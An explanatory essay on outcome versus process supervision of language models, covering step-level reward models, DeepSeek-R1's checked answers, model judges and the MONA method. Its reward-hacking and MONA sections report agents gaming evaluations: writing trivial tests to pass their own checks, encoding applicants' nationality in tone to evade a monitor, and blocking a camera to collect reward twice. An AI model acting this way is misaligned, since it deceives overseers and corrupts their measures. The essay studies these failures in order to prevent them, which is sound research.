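In most of the earlier cases, an outcome was an event in the world, such as a rearrest or an election result. When a language model works on a mathematics problem, the outcome is usually the result of the model's own attempt, which a program can check in seconds. Because the developer can check every attempt, selective labels are not a problem here.

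Checking answers still doesn't measure whether the reasoning is sound. One school problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. A model correctly worked out that he uses six a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", doubled the six and answered 12. The answer is right, so a program that checks only answers gives it full marks.

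Outcome supervision trains a model on the end result, while process supervision trains it on judgments of each step. In the symbols used earlier, Y is the checked answer, D is a person's verdict on a step, and Y* is sound reasoning.

### Early comparisons in mathematics

The face-mask answer comes from *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* by Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022). They trained one version of a language model only on whether its final answers were right, and another to imitate worked solutions written by people. Each version made 96 attempts at a problem and chose one, either by taking the most common answer or by using a reward model. People then looked for mistakes in the reasoning behind correct answers.

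| Training | How the model chose an attempt | Wrong answers | Faulty reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Worked solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Worked solutions | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Worked solutions | Reward model trained on ratings of steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

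Training on final answers produced nearly as many right answers and needed far less human writing, but the model more often reached those answers through faulty reasoning. The ratings of the reasoning were noisy. The 19.8% in the top row is an average across raters. It falls to 7.9% if we count only solutions that both raters faulted, and rises to 31.7% if we count those that at least one rater faulted.

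The reward model trained on final answers also learned something about steps. Its predictions agreed with people's ratings of the steps 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that the finding may be specific to mathematics, where a faulty step seldom leads to the right answer.

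*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used a stronger model, harder problems and many more ratings. People rated about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and a reward model learned from these ratings to predict the probability that each step was correct. Multiplying the steps' probabilities gave the solution's score, which was the chance that every step was right. If four steps each have a 95% chance of being right and a fifth has a 30% chance, the solution scores 0.95⁴ × 0.30 ≈ 0.24.

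When this reward model picked the best of many attempts, its choice was correct for 78.2% of a standard set of competition problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, its choice was correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers.

The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison in which only the labels differed. Labeling steps still gave clearly better results. They used their large reward model in place of human raters to keep costs down. They also found that labeling whole solutions with this model worked better than automatically checking the answers, because the check counts a solution as correct even when faulty reasoning happens to reach the right answer.

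The human raters had seen the correct final answers, so their judgments contained some information about outcomes. Lightman and colleagues also used their reward models only to choose among finished solutions, not to train a model. Training a model to get higher scores from a reward model is a much harder test of that reward model.

### Why DeepSeek-R1 used checked answers

The Chinese company DeepSeek chose checked answers for exactly that kind of training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first version, R1-Zero, that learned to reason through reinforcement learning without any human demonstrations. The model made 16 attempts at each question. It earned a verifiable reward for a correct answer or working code, and another for using the required format. Training then compared each attempt with the others:

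advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Leaving the format aside, suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The average reward is 0.25, so each right attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes everything in the four right attempts more likely, including any faulty steps.

R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also began to pause, re-examine its work and try other approaches, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so.

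DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning because it had found them vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what was wanted. Retraining the reward models would also have taken a lot of computing power. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's decisions, adds that DeepSeek found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. The company also suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

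Checking answers still took work. The websites that supplied 7,655 programming problems did not publish their tests, so DeepSeek had a language model write some. DeepSeek then discarded the tests that gave wrong results on correct programs and, from the rest, kept those that caught mistakes in faulty ones.

DeepSeek had no such checks for writing and general conversation, so it used reward models. It applied the reward for helpfulness and safety only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. It also rewarded the model for reasoning in one language, which slightly lowered performance but made the result easier for people to read.

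### Model judges in 2026

Developers still combine checks with judgments, but language models now supply many of the judgments. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 grades its own answers against rubrics, which replace the older kind of reward model. Kimi K3, another Chinese model, learns from a judge that writes a rubric and compares answers in a tournament. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites research that found that using checks for closed questions and rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone.

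Agnihotri and Kapoor tested how close a model judge can come to an answer key. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 5,584 mathematics problems, changing only the reward. The judge read each solution without seeing the correct answer and estimated the probability that its answer was right. To make these probabilities more accurate, they averaged them over both orders of the judge's answer options and rescaled the result using 1,024 labelled answers from other models.

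| Reward | Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems |
|---|---|
| No further training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary model judge | 75.5% |
| Calibrated model judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

Earlier research had found that models in this family can improve even when the reward is meaningless. Here the random reward gave almost no gain, so the improvement came from the judge's verdicts.

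The judge was less useful on the 1,758 problems that the small model mostly failed. Training on these alone raised accuracy to 75.3% with the answer key and 74.1% with the judge. The judge had become overconfident, giving solutions an average 28% chance of being right when only 17% were.

Hard problems also expose a weakness of the answer key. If every attempt fails, every attempt gets the same reward and the model learns nothing. Agnihotri and Kapoor therefore tried a mixed reward in which a right answer earned 1 and a wrong one earned

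0.5 × the expected share of steps before the first error

If the judge is sure that a ten-step solution first goes wrong at step 7, the solution earns 0.5 × 6/10 = 0.3. If the first error is at step 2, it earns 0.05. This mixture reached 75.7%, the highest score on the hard problems, though the differences between the three rewards were too small to rule out chance.

The researchers trained each model only once, and their own company built the judge, which was about 15 times the size of the model it graded. The result is good evidence that a stronger model can replace an answer key in mathematics, but it provides little evidence about whether a model can grade one more capable than itself.

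### When the score rises and the work gets worse

Reward hacking is what a construct gap becomes when training keeps changing a model's behaviour to raise its reward.

*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) describes an agent trained against a learned judge that scored each of its actions. The agent's scores kept rising, but the share of tasks it completed peaked and then fell. The paper suggests that the judge had learned from too few examples and that the agent had drifted towards behaviour unlike them. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) rates judges that score steps as easier to exploit than judges trained on final results, partly because a model can pad its reasoning with long, empty steps.

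How often hacking occurs depends on the judge and the length of training. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's run on hard problems, the judge accepted 9–10% of wrong answers, and this share did not grow. But even their longer run produced only 25,600 attempts, compared with more than 5 million for R1-Zero, so the model had far fewer chances to find the judge's weaknesses.

Hacking can also spread over several actions, which makes it harder to spot. In *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), an agent wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which credits an action with the rewards that follow it, taught the agent to write correct but trivial tests. The agent earned a high reward, but its programs did badly on tests it had not written.

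In a second experiment, the agent rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but the agent learned to convey it through tone. In one example, it described the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh.

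The monitor found almost nothing to penalise, yet the decisions scored better than should have been possible without knowing nationality. When the researchers changed only the applicants' nationalities, the agent's performance fell sharply, which confirmed that its decisions depended on them. The researchers think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training began, so the penalty may not have taught it to hide its reasoning. In one run they accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the agent still conveyed it through tone.

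### The argument for approving plans in advance

In 2014, Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, proposed approval-directed agents. Most designs give an agent a goal and let it look for ways to achieve it. An approval-directed agent instead estimates how highly an overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano argued that mistakes would do less damage this way. If the overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent will do careless work, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error from people who might correct it.

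Stuhlmüller and Byun extended the case to machine learning in general in Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), written for a research organisation that built tools for reasoning. Their argument has roughly these premises:

1. For many important tasks, such as setting policy or forecasting decades ahead, results come too late to train on or never come at all.
2. Where developers can measure results, the measure doesn't fully separate things that are good from things that only seem good.
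3. As systems become more capable, they will find whatever raises the measure most easily, even if that means tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions.
4. People can often judge a plan by its reasoning. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly in space because they understood its parts and the procedure.
5. Developers can break long tasks into short ones that people understand, and train a system on judgments of each.

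The conclusion is that developers should supervise the process wherever they can. The first premise is hard to dispute, and research proposals illustrate it well. The hiring, health-cost and policing cases support the second. The third is a prediction about future systems, though the trivial tests and the coded loan applications show the behaviour on a small scale.

The fifth premise is the weakest. Ought acknowledges that in computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end on results outperformed systems made of understandable parts. DeepSeek-R1, three years later, was another success for training on results. Confidence in the telescope's design also rested partly on past outcomes, because it followed years of engineering tests.

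### How MONA works

Judging each step isn't enough if training also passes later rewards back to earlier steps. The agent then learns steps that look good to the judge and also set up a high score later. Farquhar and colleagues' method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), cuts this connection. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action to maximise

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward for the action itself, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards for the next two, and γ sets how much later rewards count. MONA chooses it to maximise

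immediate reward + approval

Approval is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. Nothing that happens later affects the reward for the action.

Suppose an overseer slightly prefers thorough tests to trivial ones, but trivial tests are much easier to pass.

| | Trivial tests | Thorough tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for writing the tests, including approval | 0.7 | 0.9 |
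| Later reward for passing them | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Total that ordinary training uses (γ = 1) | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Reward that MONA uses when the agent writes the tests | 0.7 | 0.9 |

MONA trains the agent to write thorough tests, which the overseer prefers, while ordinary training favours trivial ones. The agent still learns to write programs that pass the tests, because MONA rewards that action separately.

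In the programming experiment, MONA earned a lower measured reward than ordinary training but produced better programs. In the loan experiment, the agent scored about as well as anyone could without knowing nationality, and changing the nationalities did not affect its performance. Both methods used the same rewards, so MONA's advantage did not come from a better judge.

A third experiment used a simple grid with two blocks, where an agent was meant to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the task once it detected a block going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead used one block to obstruct the camera's view and then collected the reward twice, but the MONA agent did not. When the researchers made the overseer's forecasts less accurate, the agent had to plan several steps ahead to do the task well, but they could still find a planning distance at which it did not cheat.

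These demonstrations are small, and the researchers designed them to make hacking possible. The language-model tasks had only two steps, and the programming agent started with an instruction to write incorrect solutions so that it had room to improve. A further experiment tested whether ordinary training would teach two bidders to collude in auctions, but it was inconclusive because the bidders never settled into collusion.

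MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single action. An agent can still write a program that recognises the expected tests and prints the right outputs, or flatter a user in one reply. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step no larger than an overseer can evaluate accurately.

The method can also make an agent less capable. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players first thought was a mistake and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best possible strategy if the approval is perfect. They also prove that the agent will do at least as well as an expert if approval reflects how well that expert would do after each action. There is no such guarantee with real overseers. In January 2025 the researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of the time,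 because developers could still catch most hacks and correct the reward.

### Plans the overseer cannot follow

Christiano himself described the main difficulty in a 2018 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. In his example, an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with physics that nobody can follow. The overseer can either approve the design and see what happens, or refuse and give up everything the AI could do that people don't understand.

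Whether refusing plans the overseer can't follow is worthwhile depends on how often they are harmful and how much harm they do. Suppose 90 of every 100 such plans bring a benefit of 1, and the other 10 appear to succeed but cause a loss of 20. Approving them all brings an average of (90 − 200)/100 = −1.1 per plan. If the loss were 5, the average would be +0.4. A developer who looked only at the measured results would record 100 successes in either case.

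Overseers don't need to be able to devise a plan to judge it, since checking a plan is usually easier than producing one. They can ask the agent to explain its reasons, although this gives the agent another chance to persuade them, much as polished answers persuade chatbot raters. In 2014, Christiano proposed strengthening the overseer as the agent improves, partly with help from earlier agents.

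An overseer can also consult a research team or a prediction market, but better forecasters bring a new risk. In the loan experiment, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict that the agent would score well. An overseer that based approval on the market price would then reward the hack without knowing about it.

### Results that return through approval

That example raises another objection. An overseer has to learn which actions turn out well, and if the overseer learns this from results, then training on the overseer's approval is still indirectly training on outcomes.

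Farquhar and colleagues tested this by replacing the judge's approval with a simulated result. After the agent rewrote a loan application, a fixed copy of the model made the loan decision, and the quality of that decision served as the approval. The agent soon learned to signal nationality to the copy through the tone of its text. MONA removed the agent's incentive to set up its later actions, but not its incentive to influence the copy.

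Many systems that their developers call process supervision have this weakness. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that judges of agents' actions often have to estimate whether an action was correct from how the task ended. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further and trains a judge of steps by rewarding it only for predicting whether the final result is right. The judge can therefore be trained without labels for individual steps, and its verdicts may well be accurate in mathematics. In the loan task, however, the same training could teach it to score a doubtful tone as a useful step.

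Under MONA, an overseer can still draw on experience, such as a senior programmer's knowledge from past projects that thin tests cause trouble, as long as its approval doesn't depend on observing the consequences of the agent's own action. A developer who regularly retrains the overseer on the agent's latest results could slowly undo this protection. If trivial tests keep leading to high scores, the retrained overseer will come to approve of them, in a loop like the one between patrols and crime records.

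This seems to conflict with the chatbot experiments in which raters gave better feedback after seeing simulated consequences. Farquhar and colleagues discuss that work but prefer forecasts, because showing overseers the results can bring back multi-step hacks. The two methods suit different problems. A shopping assistant can mislead a customer in a single reply, which MONA would not prevent. An agent that works for hours has many chances to shape the results a rater will later see.

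### Christiano's warning and the case for checks

Christiano warned in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, which Farquhar and colleagues cite, that AI systems may learn to subvert evaluations so that they only seem good. This is close to the third premise of the process argument. The experiments above show that training on scores can produce hidden hacks, but they don't show how soon such hacks could become dangerous.

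Supporters of verifiable rewards can reply that human or model judges would make the problem worse. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* argues that a right-or-wrong reward is informative enough even for long reasoning in mathematics and code. A judge of steps may teach a model to write steps that merely look correct. The book also argues that a model might never have learned to correct itself if a judge had marked down every false start. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* proposes checking steps by program too, for example by testing whether each operation returns the type of data it should, so that there is no learned judge to manipulate.

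This reply is convincing when the check covers everything the developer wants. Uesato and colleagues recommend rewarding results when a reliable and complete measure exists, and judging the process otherwise. Both situations occur in the MONA programming experiment. Every problem came with 10 to 20 good tests that the agent had not written, which the researchers used only to measure its real performance. A developer with those tests could have rewarded the agent for passing them, which would have removed its reason to write trivial tests of its own. MONA is for tasks where nobody has such tests and the agent's own work affects how well it appears to have done.
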